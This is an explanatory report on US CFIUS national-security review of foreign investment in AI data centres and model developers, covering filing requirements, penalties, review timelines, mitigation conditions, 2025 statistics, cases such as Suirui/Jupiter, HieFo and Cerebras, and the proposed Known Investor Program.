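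The export-control entries in a notice cover items that the company makes, develops or trades in. A data centre that buys chips for its own use arguably does none of these, so it may not have to list them. But a reviewer could use the number and type of chips to estimate how much training the site can support and how much advanced computing power its foreign owner could rent out remotely.

The Code of Federal Regulations requires parties filing a real-estate declaration to state whether the foreign buyer may physically enter the property, keep others out, develop it or attach structures to it. The declaration for buying into a business has no equivalent item, although an investor with inspection rights could walk through the server halls.

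Neither form requires a list of tenants. In a notice, the campus company must identify the federal agencies it supplies, directly or indirectly. It must also name any company under whose brand it provides services, such as a cloud firm that resells the campus's capacity. But the parties report more remote government subcontracts only if they know about them. A tenant doing classified work may not tell its landlord, so the landlord can file a complete notice that omits the most sensitive tenant on the site.

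These gaps don't limit what CFIUS can find out. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Obligation of parties or other persons to provide information*, the parties must supply whatever the committee needs for a full assessment, and it can obtain information by subpoena. They have two business days to answer a question about a declaration and three to answer one about a notice, unless CFIUS grants an extension. If they miss the deadline, CFIUS can reject the filing. An AI company would benefit from documenting its tenants, chips and access rules before it files.

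CFIUS often asks for other information that the regulations don't list, including the company's internal governance documents, a table of its shareholders and the presentation it showed to investors, which can reveal how much the investor learned before anyone signed a contract. CFIUS may also ask which side approached the other first.

### Limited partners and investors who act together

Fund managers often promise their limited partners that they will keep their names private. In a May 2023 answer quoted by Torres Trade Law, the Treasury Department said that CFIUS often asks for the identity, home jurisdiction and ultimate ownership of foreign limited partners, whatever the fund has agreed with them. Covington (2023), a law firm, took this as confirmation that CFIUS now requires details of every limited partner. But the answer says that CFIUS "may request" the information and that the scope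 depends on the transaction. The committee's filing guidance still classes detailed information on limited partners as something it frequently requests but the regulations do not require. This information includes the partners' governance and contractual rights, on which CFIUS's jurisdiction depends.

A manager can therefore file without a full list of partners, but it needs to have one ready. Three business days is very little time to get permission from fifty investors, so the safest course is for the fund's original agreement to give the manager the right to name them to CFIUS. The manager can also mark the list as confidential from the other party to the deal, so that a campus developer, for example, need not learn who invests in the fund buying into its project.

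Backers that don't have to file may still appear in another investor's filing. The Gulf fund's charts must show who owns the campus company before and after the deal, so they would include the Canadian pension fund's 9% and the American-run fund's share. If the American-run fund is also part of the deal under review, CFIUS could then ask who its limited partners are and learn about the foreign insurer.

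In a notice, the parties must disclose any formal or informal arrangement to act together on matters affecting the American business, whether among the investor's foreign owners or between the investor and other foreign persons, and attach the documents. For example, if a second state fund bought 25% of the campus company and promised to vote with the Gulf fund on the annual budget, the parties would have to disclose that promise. The two funds would together have 55%, although neither has a majority alone. The declaration has no matching entry, but the parties would have to mention the promise if it could give the Gulf fund control.

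According to Cleary Gottlieb's *Is Your U.S.-Sponsored Private Equity Fund a Foreign Person for CFIUS Purposes* (2021), CFIUS may consider whether foreign limited partners have an arrangement that would let them collectively control a fund's general partner. Informal arrangements leave few written records, so CFIUS relies heavily on the parties to disclose them.

CFIUS can check a claim that an investor is passive against the contracts. In one of the Treasury's examples, a notice describes a second foreign investor as passive, but the parties later reveal that it has the right to appoint two directors. In that case, CFIUS may reject the notice without finishing its review. Frequent filers may eventually give much of this information in advance through the Known Investor Program, which the Treasury expects to introduce in 2027 (Fitzgerald, 2026, *US expects to introduce fast-track foreign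 investment next year, official says*). The program's pilot questionnaire was longer than an ordinary filing, according to HSF Kramer.

### Fees and confidentiality

A declaration is free. The fee for a notice depends on the value of the transaction, according to CFIUS:

| Value of the transaction | Fee |
|---|---|
| Under $500,000 | None |
| $500,000 to under $5 million | $750 |
| $5 million to under $50 million | $7,500 |
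| $50 million to under $250 million | $75,000 |
| $250 million to under $750 million | $150,000 |
| $750 million or more | $300,000 |

The fee to file a notice for the Gulf fund's deal would be $300,000, or 0.025% of the deal's value. Parties that start with a declaration and then file a notice still pay the fee for the notice, according to the Treasury Department's *Fact Sheet for Interim Rule on CFIUS Filing Fees*. The fees are small relative to large AI deals, but the review period doesn't begin until the Treasury has received or waived the fee.

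CFIUS may not make public anything the parties file, and people cannot obtain it through Freedom of Information Act requests. CFIUS treats even the existence of a filing as confidential, including when the parties withdraw it or the committee rejects it. An official who leaks the material can be fined or imprisoned. CFIUS may disclose it in court and administrative proceedings, to Congress, and to other American agencies and allied governments that need it for national security. The parties may publish what they choose.

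Confidentiality rules protect investors' secrets and give them a reason to file voluntarily. They also keep neighbours, customers and rival investors from using the filing to find out who owns the campus. Any public record of the owners has to come from other sources, such as securities disclosures and state ownership lists.

### Penalties for false or missing information

The chief executive of each party, or someone the party has authorised, must certify the filing, according to CFIUS's *Submission Instructions*. The parties must then report material changes while the case is pending. For example, if a defence contractor signed a lease at the campus during the review, the parties would probably have to tell CFIUS promptly.

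The maximum penalty for a material misstatement, an omission or a false certification is $5 million per violation. It was $250,000 before 26 December 2024 (WorldECR, 2024). The penalties now also cover false answers outside a filing, for example when CFIUS asks about a deal that nobody notified (Crowell, *CFIUS Finalizes Regulations to Increase Penalties, Expand Subpoena Authority*).

In 2024 CFIUS fined one party $1.25 million, the maximum at the time, for five material misstatements in a notice and later submissions. They included forged documents and signatures, and the foreign buyer had misrepresented where the money for the deal came from. CFIUS rejected the filing, and the parties abandoned the deal. Five such violations could now bring a fine of up to $25 million.

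CFIUS does not fine every violation. Its *Enforcement and Penalty Guidelines* list the factors it weighs, including intent, attempts at concealment, harm to national security and whether the party reported itself. A company that receives a penalty notice has 15 business days to ask for reconsideration. CFIUS has sent some violators a letter instead of fining them, including a first-time offender that was late with a mandatory declaration and had done no harm.

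CFIUS can also reopen a deal it has already cleared if a party misstated or omitted material information. For the Gulf fund, this could be more expensive than the fine, because CFIUS might impose new conditions on one of the campus's main shareholders when the campus is already running and has $6 billion of debt to repay.

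## How a US review reaches a decision, and what it has decided in AI cases

The Gulf fund in the campus example has now filed, and CFIUS must answer within a fixed number of days. For a declaration, the limit is 30 days. CFIUS can then clear the deal, ask for a full notice, open a review on its own authority, or tell the parties that it can't reach a conclusion from the declaration alone. In that last case the parties may close, but the government can still review the deal later.

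A notice usually begins as a draft. In 2025 CFIUS took about five business days on average to comment on a draft and three to accept the final version, according to its annual report to Congress for that year. Acceptance starts a review of up to 45 days. If the agencies need longer, they open an investigation of up to 45 more days, which they can extend once by 15 days in extraordinary circumstances. A deal that would give a foreign government control goes to investigation unless the agencies determine that it will not harm national security. The Gulf fund therefore has a second reason to hesitate before stipulating that its purchase is "foreign government-controlled".

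If CFIUS finds no unresolved risk, it clears the deal and the parties get a "safe harbor". Neither CFIUS nor the President can reopen the case, except for reasons such as a material misstatement or a material breach of a mitigation agreement. If a risk remains and no conditions would resolve it, the parties can abandon the deal or CFIUS can refer it to the President, who alone can prohibit it. The President has 15 days to decide and must announce the decision publicly. Before blocking a deal, the President must find credible evidence that the investor might take action that threatens national security. The President must also find that laws other than emergency economic powers don't give enough protection.

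These periods total 120 days, but many cases last longer because the parties withdraw their notice and refile it, which starts the periods again. They do this mostly to gain time to consider the conditions CFIUS wants, after it has told them that the deal poses a risk. Parties withdrew 61 of the 207 notices filed in 2025, 58 of them during the investigation. They refiled 51 and abandoned the other ten deals, three for commercial reasons and seven because CFIUS could not find adequate conditions or the parties would not accept the ones it proposed.

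The clock also stops when Congress lets the agencies' funding lapse. Three lapses affected cases filed in 2025: from 1 October to 12 November 2025, from 31 January to 3 February 2026, and from 14 February to 30 April 2026. The last was limited to parts of the Department of Homeland Security, but it suspended the deadlines in every case. Together the lapses lasted 123 days. For a case that CFIUS accepted on 1 December 2025, the last two lapses moved the investigation deadline from about the end of February to about 19 May. CFIUS's published averages, 45 days for cases that close in review and 83 for those that close in investigation, leave out the suspended days.

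Covington (2026) told clients in August that turnover had also left CFIUS with fewer senior career officials, who now had to run newer programmes such as the outbound investment rules as well. As a result, proposed conditions arrived later and in rougher form. Political appointees sometimes raised questions near the end of a case, or asked the parties to withdraw and refile a deal that had seemed close to approval. Covington sees only its own clients' cases, but CFIUS's use of its 15-day extension rose from once in 2023 to twice in 2024 and eight times in 2025.

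### Threat, vulnerability and consequence

The law requires CFIUS to base any mitigation agreement, and any referral to the President, on an analysis of threat, vulnerability and consequence. Treasury's regulations define threat as the foreign investor's intent and capability to harm national security. Vulnerability is how far the nature of the American business exposes national security to harm. Consequence is the effect on national security that could reasonably follow if the investor exploited that vulnerability. Threat and vulnerability can differ within the same deal. A defence laboratory, for example, is vulnerable whoever buys it, but a trusted buyer may pose little threat.

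CFIUS keeps its analyses confidential, so the best public illustration comes from a case that reached court. In 2020 the Chinese videoconferencing group Suirui bought Jupiter Systems, a small Californian company whose equipment arranges many video feeds on a wall of screens. The threat was that a company on the American list of Chinese military companies held an indirect interest in Suirui and could appoint one of its directors, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Department of Justice's First Lawsuit Enforcing a Presidential Order* (2026). The vulnerability was that military and critical-infrastructure systems contained Jupiter's products. The complaint in the Department of Justice's *United States of America v. Suirui Group Co., Ltd* (2026) describes the consequence as unauthorised access to data and the disabling of critical systems.

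The data centre vulnerabilities that WilmerHale lists are concentrated sensitive data, controlled chips, and control systems that an intruder could manipulate. An intruder who shuts down a server hall's cooling, for example, can stop the work inside without touching the servers. The consequence of a breach depends on the tenants, and would be greater if a defence contractor rented part of the campus. A model developer's main vulnerability is its file of weights, and the consequence of theft depends on what the model can do. Stealing a model that finds unknown flaws in widely used software would be far more serious than stealing one that writes advertisements.

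To assess the threat, CFIUS considers whether a foreign government controls the investor, whether the investor has significant ties to third parties who might do harm, and whether it has made several investments in one sector. That last factor matters for funds such as MGX, which has stakes in both OpenAI and Anthropic. Each stake may look harmless alone, but a reviewer can consider them together. In an August 2026 national security strategy for science and technology, the White House also told CFIUS to consider American technological leadership and how far a deal would advance American innovation. A foreign backer could therefore argue that its money helps a developer stay ahead of Chinese rivals.

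Freshfields' *Jupiter Out of Orbit* (2026) observes that once CFIUS has found a compelling vulnerability, it generally has little difficulty constructing a threat if the investor is Chinese. It advises negotiating conditions instead of arguing that no risk exists, unless CFIUS has misunderstood a fact. Freshfields is paid to handle such negotiations, but the Jupiter ruling supports the advice.

CFIUS also leaves a risk alone if another law deals with it adequately. This has begun to matter for personal data, since a Justice Department programme now restricts transfers of Americans' sensitive data to China and a few other countries. Covington reports that the department obtained conditions in 14% of the cases it led in the 2025 fiscal year, less than half its average over the previous five years. It pressed less for conditions where no party had close ties to China or another country of concern.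 CFIUS can review the Gulf fund's stake because the campus holds three million medical records, but those records may not lead to any conditions.

### Conditions for a data centre or a model developer

CFIUS doesn't publish its mitigation agreements, but its annual report lists the types of condition it used in 2025. The table applies them to the two kinds of AI business.

| Purpose | Data centre | Model developer |
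|---|---|---|
| Control visits | A security officer approves foreign visitors before they enter the server halls | The same rule covers offices where staff train models |
| Limit information | The investor gets financial reports but no tenant list, site plans or chip counts | The investor gets financial reports but no weights or training methods |
| Separate systems | The network that runs power and cooling has no connection to the investor's | The weights stay on a separate network that only named employees can use |
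| Fix locations | The company tells the government before it moves customers' data, and waits for its non-objection | Weights and training clusters stay in the United States |
| Vet suppliers | Only approved vendors supply servers and remote-management software | The company vets any contractor before giving it access to its systems |
| Protect supply | Government customers keep their capacity for a set period | Agencies that rely on a model keep access to it for a set period |

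These conditions suit an investor that wants a return and can accept knowing less about the company. The Gulf fund might find the rule on information the hardest to accept. A director normally sees the tenant list, because the tenants' rent repays $6 billion of loans. CFIUS could let the fund keep its board seat but bar its director from meetings about particular tenants, or require a director the government has approved.

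Under a proxy agreement, the investor hands its votes to people acceptable to the government. CFIUS named this condition in its annual report for the first time this year, and Kirkland & Ellis' *CFIUS at 50* (2026) reads this as a sign that CFIUS is willing to separate ownership from control instead of blocking a deal. The investor still receives its share of the profits, but a fund that had invested to secure computing power for its own country would lose most of the benefit it sought.

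Treasury and at least one other agency monitor each agreement through reports, outside audits and site visits. At the end of 2025 CFIUS was monitoring 234 agreements and sets of conditions, and its agencies had made 40 site visits that year. At that rate each company would receive a visit about once every six years. Kirkland & Ellis and Covington both attribute the fall from 79 visits in 2024 to the funding lapses or the loss of staff. But Mondaq gives 43 visits for 2023, so 2024 looks like the exception.

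The Trump administration has said since February 2025 that it wants fewer open-ended agreements and more concrete steps that a company can finish by a set date. A company could move servers to a separate network by such a date, but it would need to keep an investor's engineers away from a model's weights for as long as the investment lasts.

### What CFIUS did in 2025

CFIUS handled 347 filings in 2025: 140 declarations and 207 notices. It cleared 92 of the declarations (66%), asked for a full notice in 36 cases (26%) and could not reach a conclusion in 11. The parties withdrew the remaining one. In 2024 it cleared 78% of declarations and asked for a notice in 15%.

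The National Law Review suggests that parties used the short form for deals too complicated for it, or that CFIUS raised its standard. Covington also points to the strain of the autumn shutdown. The published figures aren't enough to determine which explanation is right, but they make the short form a less promising option than it was.

There were fewer deals than the 347 filings, because CFIUS counts a refiled notice again and also counts a notice that follows a declaration. The National Law Review estimates about 274 separate transactions, compared with 269 in 2024. The difference matters for CFIUS's most quoted figure, that it cleared 67% of transactions within the first 30 or 45 days. Holland & Knight (2026) applies the percentage to all filings, which can't be right, because only 93 notices avoided an investigation, and together with the 92 cleared declarations they make up at most 53%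 of filings. The same cases make up about two thirds of the estimated 274 transactions.

Commentators also disagree about how many deals CFIUS allowed only on conditions. Holland & Knight and The National Law Review give 15, while Mondaq gives 25. The 15 are notices that CFIUS cleared after signing a mitigation agreement, so those deals went ahead with conditions attached. The 25 are all the notices in which CFIUS used any protective measure, including some for deals that the parties gave up. Besides the 15, they comprise:

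- two agreements that dealt with leftover risks after the parties had abandoned the deal;
- five sets of conditions in letters that approved a withdrawal;
- two sets of interim measures that CFIUS imposed while a case was pending;
- apparently one negotiated interim arrangement, which CFIUS mentions only in a footnote.

Covington's figure of about 8% of notices seems to be based on a third count, the 17 signed agreements. The count of 15 is better for an investor estimating the chance of a conditional clearance. It is 7% of all notices, or 9% if refiled notices are counted only once.

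The choice of denominator also changes the trend. The National Law Review compares 7% in 2025 with 9.6% in 2024, 21% in 2023 and 23% in 2022, and concludes that mitigation is still declining. But only the 7% figure includes refiled notices. Without them, the 2025 rate is about 9%, nearly the same as in 2024. The wider count was also flat, at 25 notices in both 2024 and 2025, after 43 in 2023. CFIUS's use of conditions fell sharply between 2023 and 2024, before President Trump returned to office, and has barely changed since.

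Few of the filings came from data-centre businesses. The industry category that covers computing infrastructure, data processing and web hosting had six notices and two declarations in 2025, about 2% of the total, up from one of each in 2023. Some campuses may have been counted in other categories, such as property. Makers of chips and other electronic components accounted for 17 notices, up from four in 2024.

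Investors from the United Arab Emirates filed 18 notices. Over three years, about two thirds of the country's notices concerned finance, information and services, the group that includes software and computing. Chinese investors filed the most notices, 33, but ranked outside the top three when each deal was counted once, so many of the 33 must have been second or third attempts at the same deal.

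CFIUS counts prohibitions by the year a deal was filed, and the President prohibited two of the deals filed in 2025. These were almost certainly Suirui's purchase of Jupiter and a deal involving the chip company HieFo, which was prohibited on 2 January 2026. Kirkland & Ellis counts by the date of the order, so its two prohibitions for 2025 are Jupiter and Nippon Steel's purchase of U.S. Steel. A prohibition need not be final. President Biden blocked the U.S. Steel deal in January 2025, but CFIUS approved it under a mitigation agreement after a new review.

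### Deals that nobody filed

CFIUS looks for deals that the parties have not filed with it, using commercial databases, news reports, intelligence, tips from the public, and referrals from other agencies and Congress. In 2025 it identified thousands of deals that might fall within its powers. It investigated 90 of them, opened official inquiries into 62 and requested filings for nine. In two other cases the parties filed after CFIUS contacted them but before it made a formal request. It had requested 12 filings in 2024 and 13 in 2023, according to Mondaq.

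An investor whose unfiled deal comes to CFIUS's notice is therefore unlikely to have to file. Ignoring the nine is still risky, because CFIUS chose them for their sensitivity and describes cases from this route as among its most complex. Covington has also seen numerous inquiries over the past year about deals by investors from allied and partner countries, though it says agencies will often settle their questions without a formal filing.

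Suirui bought Jupiter Systems for $7.5 million in February 2020 without filing with CFIUS, and the government learned of the sale only years later, according to The Wire China's *Behind the Screens* (2026). In March 2024 CFIUS asked for a notice, which the parties filed that October. CFIUS rejected it in January 2025 because the parties had answered questions late. They would not refile, so Treasury opened a review itself in April. In July President Trump ordered Suirui to sell Jupiter within 120 days. CFIUS extended the deadline twice, to 3 February 2026. Six days after it passed, the Justice Department filed its first lawsuit to enforce such an order.

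On 26 May the district court took control of Jupiter away from Suirui and gave it to a receiver, an independent manager who answers to the court. Nobody disputed that courts cannot review the President's findings. The government had said the companies could not argue in that court that CFIUS had denied them a fair process. The court considered the argument but rejected it, because CFIUS had shared its concerns and unclassified evidence with the companies and given them a chance to reply. Suirui also objected that nobody had shown any misconduct while it owned Jupiter. The court answered that the danger came from Suirui's control of the company, regardless of its past conduct.

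The companies appealed, and on 3 June the court refused to suspend the receivership during the appeal. Two weeks later the receiver warned that Jupiter would run out of cash by the middle of July, according to Freshfields. In September Kirkland & Ellis described the case as still in litigation. The ruling is preliminary, and a higher court could still reverse it. It is already bad news for an AI investor that plans to close a deal first and contest any objections afterwards, because a court can remove the investor from control before the case is decided.

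### The AI and compute cases

CFIUS's annual report doesn't name the companies involved. The public learns of a case from a presidential order, a court file, a company's own disclosures or a leak to the press, and only the first two are official records. CFIUS counts nine presidential decisions on notices filed from 2016 to 2025. None stopped an investment in a frontier-model developer or in a data centre built for AI. The closest cases concern other kinds of computing sites and the chips that AI runs on.

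In June 2022 **MineOne**, a company ultimately majority-owned by Chinese nationals, bought land within a mile of Francis E. Warren Air Force Base in Wyoming, which houses part of the US nuclear missile force. It then installed cryptocurrency-mining machines there. On 13 May 2024 President Biden ordered MineOne to remove the equipment within 90 days and sell the land within 120. The government objected to both the location and the specialised foreign-made equipment, which it believed could be used for surveillance.

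Nobody had filed the purchase, and CFIUS learned of it from a public tip. The press supplied a possible source for the warning: the New York Times reported in October 2023 that Microsoft, which ran a data centre nearby, had alerted CFIUS the year before. Biden's order was the first to use the power over land that Congress had granted in 2018. (Holland & Knight attributes one of the 2025 orders to a site's location, but CFIUS describes both of those as purchases of a US business.)

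MineOne did no AI work, but an AI campus has the same features that worried the government: large numbers of imported machines, heavy power use and constant network traffic. A foreign owner could lose a site near a military base even if it had no sensitive customers there.

**HieFo** is the newest official case. In April 2024 the company bought a chip business from EMCORE for about $3 million, and neither side filed with CFIUS. The business makes indium phosphide chips, which send and receive the light signals in fibre-optic links. One of HieFo's founders had said the company would serve telecoms, data centres and "AI connectivity" (Pickard 2026, *White House Orders Divestiture Of Digital Chip Business Following CFIUS Investigation*).

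CFIUS took up HieFo's $3 million purchase from EMCORE in 2025. It worried that HieFo would have access to EMCORE's know-how and that chips might be diverted to customers linked to China. On 2 January 2026, President Trump ordered HieFo to sell the business on the ground that a Chinese citizen controlled the company. The nationality of one person can therefore be enough, even if the buyer is not a foreign state's fund or a subsidiary of a Chinese group. The price was also tiny next to the cost of an AI campus, so a supplier's place in the chain that connects AI servers can matter far more to CFIUS than its value.

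The **Rain AI** case is known only from press reports. Rain was a Californian start-up that designed low-power AI chips. Prosperity7, a venture fund of the Saudi state oil company Aramco, was a leading investor in Rain's $25 million funding round in 2022. In November 2023 Bloomberg reported that CFIUS had made Prosperity7 sell its shares, and that Grep VC, a Silicon Valley firm, had bought them. The case was small but attracted attention because OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was an early backer of Rain.

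There was no presidential order, and CFIUS has never explained the decision, so nobody outside the case knows what rights Prosperity7 had or which risk mattered most to CFIUS. If the report is right, CFIUS secured the sale through pressure and agreement alone. That is plausible, since CFIUS lists helping a foreign investor to divest voluntarily among its mitigation measures. The case also suggests that in 2023 CFIUS did not automatically accept a friendly government's investment in AI chips. The administration and US policy towards Gulf investors have both changed since then, so the Rain case is weak evidence of what CFIUS would decide today.

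**Cerebras** falls between the official and the press cases because the company described its own review in a prospectus. When Cerebras, which makes very large AI chips, filed for a stock-market listing on 30 September 2024, it disclosed that the Abu Dhabi AI company G42 had supplied 87% of its revenue in the first half of that year and had agreed to buy $335 million of its shares. The two companies had notified CFIUS of the sale. They then changed the shares to non-voting Class N shares and asked to withdraw the notice because they believed CFIUS no longer had the power to review the sale.

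Reuters reported in October 2024 that the review was likely to delay the listing. According to press reports, American officials had worried about G42's past dealings with Chinese companies, although G42 said it had cut those ties. On 31 March 2025, six months after the prospectus, Cerebras's chief executive, Andrew Feldman, announced that CFIUS had cleared the sale. He did not say whether it had attached conditions. In October 2025 Cerebras withdrew its application to list, days after raising $1.1 billion from private investors. The review had ended six months earlier, so it can explain the delay up to March but probably not the withdrawal.

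Non-voting shares remove one source of influence, but G42 also had influence as the customer behind almost all of Cerebras's sales. CFIUS can't review a purchase contract by itself, but it can consider a company's dependence on a customer when judging what that customer could do as a shareholder. The delay mainly hurt the American company, Cerebras, which could not easily go public while its largest customer's stake was unresolved.

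## Faster review for trusted investors and agreements with Gulf states

The Trump administration wants investment from friendly countries to go through faster than G42's investment in Cerebras did. Its general policy for these investors includes the Known Investor Program. It has also made agreements with Gulf governments, whose funds invest in American AI and whose companies want American chips.

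### What the America First Investment Policy promises

President Trump set out the policy on 21 February 2025 in the White House's *Memorandum on America First Investment Policy* (2025). It welcomes capital from allies and partners, "some of whom have tremendous sovereign wealth funds". Restrictions on investors' access to sensitive American businesses "will ease in proportion to their verifiable distance and independence" from the practices of China and other adversaries. The memorandum counts Hong Kong and Macau as part of China and also lists Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and the Maduro regime in Venezuela. Treasury has since acknowledged that the Maduro regime no longer exists, according to National Law Review's *Treasury Proposes Expansion of the Outbound Investment Program* (2026).

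The memorandum calls for a fast-track process with objective standards for investors from "specified" allied and partner countries, provided they avoid partnering with adversaries. It doesn't define partnering. A joint venture with a Chinese state company would surely count, but a small holding of Chinese shares might not. The definition matters to Abu Dhabi because two of its largest state funds, ADIA and Mubadala, still invest in China, according to EnterpriseAM's *A chip deadline and a war* (2026).

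Two of the promises apply to investors from any country. The administration will speed up environmental reviews for every investment in the United States above $1 billion, which would help most large data-centre campuses. It will also keep welcoming passive investment from "all foreign persons". The memorandum's examples of passive investment include non-voting shares, while CFIUS's regulations also leave some voting stakes outside review. The memorandum also tells officials to restrict Chinese-affiliated investment in American technology, so a Chinese buyer of non-voting shares in a model developer can't be sure which instruction applies to it.

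The policy's commitment to end "overly bureaucratic, complex, and open-ended" mitigation agreements applies to investments from adversary countries, although Crowell's *President Trump Announces America First Investment Policy* takes it as a relaxation for allies. Read literally, it means CFIUS will no longer approve Chinese investors' deals on elaborate conditions, and will probably refuse many of them. Allies gain more from the sentences that follow, which favour time-limited steps in agreements generally and direct officials to devote more of their effort to investment from partner countries. So far the policy has hardly reduced the number of agreements in force, which fell by only eight in 2025, according to National Law Review's *CFIUS Releases 2025 Annual Report*.

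The memorandum binds officials only as far as existing law and budgets allow, and it gives investors no right they can enforce in court. An Emirati or Japanese fund that waits a year for clearance can't sue on the basis of the President's promise of a fast track.

### Who could become a known investor

Treasury announced in May 2025 that it would build the fast track, and published a draft design in February 2026 in its *Request for Information Pertaining to the CFIUS Known Investor Program* (2026). The memorandum had referred to specified countries, but the draft does not name any eligible countries. According to Cleary Trade Watch's *Treasury Seeks Public Input on CFIUS Known Investor Program* (2026), the criteria depend on the investor's history with CFIUS and its ties to sanctioned parties and adversary countries. Each investor would judge for itself whether it meets the criteria, without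 advice from CFIUS.

| Subject | What would disqualify an investor |
|---|---|
| Filing history | Fewer than three distinct deals filed in the past three years, or no new filing expected within 12 months |
| Results | None of those filings ended in clearance or in an inconclusive declaration |
| Compliance | A written finding in the past five years of a material misstatement to CFIUS or a material breach of its conditions |
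| Blacklists | The investor or its parent is on any of six American sanctions, export-control or military-company lists |
| Headquarters | The investor or its parent is based in an adversary country |
| Ownership | An adversary government or blacklisted party holds over 10% or can appoint a director, or another company or person from an adversary country holds over 25% |
| Leadership | Any director or officer is a national of an adversary country or mainly located there |
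| Operations | More than half of the employees, all of the factories or all of the laboratories are in adversary countries |
| Suppliers | The investor knowingly uses equipment from companies on certain blacklists, or builds it into what it sells |

Some of these limits are much stricter than others. A company with a quarter of its shares in private Chinese hands could qualify, but not if one of its directors were a Chinese citizen, even one who had long lived abroad. A manufacturer with nine of its ten factories in China could also qualify, but not if it knowingly used a single router from Huawei, the Chinese telecoms group, which is on the export blacklist. Huawei equipment is common in the Gulf, so the supplier rule could exclude more of the region's investors than the ownership rules do.

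The filing rule favours investors who have already sought influence over American companies, because it counts only deals within CFIUS's jurisdiction. An investor that always buys small stakes without special rights, like the Canadian pension fund in the campus example, would never build up the required history. The Gulf fund in the same example would not qualify either if the campus were its first American deal. Withdrawing and refiling a deal wouldn't help, because the rule requires three distinct deals.

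The investor also chooses which of its related companies to put forward. Most of the tests apply to those companies, and a few apply to their parents. As the tests are written, a state-owned group could apparently put forward the company that buys American assets and leave out a sister company that runs joint ventures in China. CFIUS might still learn about the sister company from the questionnaire, depending on how the investor answers questions about its ownership and other relationships.

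The definitions also need work. The draft defines a subsidiary as a majority-owned or controlled company that is not a portfolio company, and a portfolio company as any company in which the investor holds at least 5%. Read literally, these definitions mean that almost no company could be a subsidiary, so an investor might be unable to count filings made through its subsidiaries.

### What the questionnaire asks

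An investor that passes these tests would answer the questionnaire and certify that the answers are complete and accurate. The questionnaire covers how the investor normally behaves, while an ordinary filing describes one deal, so the answers may give a reviewer a better idea of what the investor would do inside an AI company.

The governance questions cover who owns more than 5% of the investor, which funds it has used in America over the past five years, and who sits on those funds' advisory committees. They also cover attendance at shareholder meetings, which matters because a 30% shareholder can win every ordinary vote if the holders of only half the shares take part.

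The investor would also answer questions about how it picks its board representatives, what they may pass on to colleagues, and whether it has access to the data, intellectual property or systems of companies it has invested in. It would list the vetoes it usually demands in American deals and say how often it has used them in the past five years. For a model developer, an investor's record of passing board papers to its own engineers would be more informative than the wording of one shareholders' agreement.

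On business partners, the questionnaire asks for the investor's limited partners and frequent co-investors, and for the reasons that would lead it to turn a partner down. It asks about lenders as well. The section on adversary countries then covers:

- partners there, for investments in which the investor holds at least 10%;
- its existing companies and assets there, new investments planned over the next 24 months, and expected growth over five years;
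- subsidies or other funding from those governments, and anything it sells to them;
- hardware and software that it buys there.

A fund with investments in China could therefore still qualify for faster review, but it would have to disclose future investments there to the American government. A commercial investor might find this the hardest part, since it would have to list deals it had not yet offered to anyone.

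Besides the investor's history with CFIUS, the compliance section covers conditions or prohibitions that screening authorities in other countries have imposed in the past five years, court findings of patent infringement or theft of intellectual property, and extra shares or rights that the investor bought after CFIUS cleared a first purchase. CFIUS may not otherwise hear of these follow-on purchases, because the rules for AI funding rounds allow them without a new review.

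### What vetting would change

A vetted investor would still have to file whenever the law requires it, and CFIUS would still judge each deal separately. Treasury says participation would not guarantee a particular outcome. In its request for comments, it also asks what benefits it should offer, so the programme's main attraction was undecided when investors first saw the application form.

The Known Investor Program would probably shorten reviews. *Treasury Advances CFIUS Known Investor Program And Requests Public Input* (Mondaq, 2026), a law firm's briefing, predicts that vetted investors will face fewer second-stage investigations. By CFIUS's averages for 2025, a notice that closes in the first stage takes about five weeks less than one that goes to investigation. But CFIUS already finishes about 70% of cases in the first stage, so only the other 30% could save that time.

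Vetting in advance also covers only the part of CFIUS's analysis that concerns the threat an investor poses, because the vulnerability of the American company and the consequence of harm differ from deal to deal. A vetted fund seeking a board seat at a developer with a powerful hacking model might still face a full investigation because of the model.

The same briefing describes a second benefit, in auctions. A seller may prefer an American bidder to a foreign one because the American's offer needs no clearance. A foreign bidder that could show it had passed CFIUS's vetting would be at less of a disadvantage. When several infrastructure funds are bidding for a data-centre operator, this could matter more than the weeks saved by faster review.

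Treasury has tried the questionnaire on a confidential sample of its most frequent filers from several countries. It took public comments until 18 March 2026, and in *Public Comments Closing Soon on Known Investor Program*, Squire Patton Boggs expected a final notice later in the year. Treasury appears not to have published one by early December. In September, according to Fitzgerald, an official said the programme, due in early 2027, would not formally change the review timetable. The British government has declined to create a similar fast track.

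### Objections from both directions

Swift and Soh (2026), of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington institute that favours a hard line on China, think the programme addresses the wrong problem. In *Strengthening Transparency, Eligibility, and Jurisdictional Scope in Foreign Investment Reviews*, they argue that the main difficulty for CFIUS is finding out who owns a company, and that long approval times matter less. Only investors with little to hide would volunteer for the questionnaire, and an adversary could set up an American shell company within minutes and never fill it in.

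Their cases support the general point better than the criticism of the programme. In 2015 the Chinese group Fosun bought Wright USA, which insured CIA and FBI officials, and CFIUS examined the purchase only after Fosun had access to the insurer's records. In 2016 Canyon Bridge, a Californian fund, offered $1.3 billion for the chip maker Lattice with money that turned out to come from the Chinese state. But the parties did file with CFIUS, and President Trump blocked the deal. Incorporating in America makes a foreign-controlled buyer harder to notice, but the buyer is still subject to CFIUS's powers, as the order against HieFo showed.

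Treasury's request addresses part of this objection. The programme would exempt nobody from review, and its stated purpose is to spend less effort on familiar investors without weakening scrutiny of risky ones. If it works, officials would have more time for deals like Fosun's. But the programme can't reveal who owns the companies that stay out of it. To identify those owners, Swift and Soh want the government to enforce the Corporate Transparency Act, a law on disclosing company owners, as Congress intended. They also want CFIUS to be able to review greenfield projects near sensitive sites or in the most sensitive industries.

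Their proposal would exclude investors from more countries, namely those that Commerce classes as non-market economies and those whose networks help adversaries evade sanctions. Their examples of such networks include intermediaries in Singapore, the home of Anthropic's backer GIC. If Treasury excluded a whole country because of its intermediaries, AI companies could lose investors that the policy was meant to attract.

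Investors' lawyers object that the programme requires too much information. According to Pillsbury, the requirements go well beyond a typical filing, and the programme will mainly benefit frequent filers from countries that CFIUS already regards as low-risk. Mondaq's *Observations On The CFIUS Known Investor Program* says that the scope and eventual benefits remain uncertain. An investor would therefore have to disclose its strategy, partners and internal rules before knowing what benefits it would receive.

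One thorough submission could save a frequent filer work overall, since it already sends CFIUS much of this material with each deal. That depends on how often the investor must update its answers and on whether CFIUS stops asking the same questions during a review. Treasury asked for comments on the frequency of updates and on which questions take the most time. Until it settles these points, the lawyers have the stronger argument, because a fund that files three deals in three years could easily spend more effort on the questionnaire than it saves.

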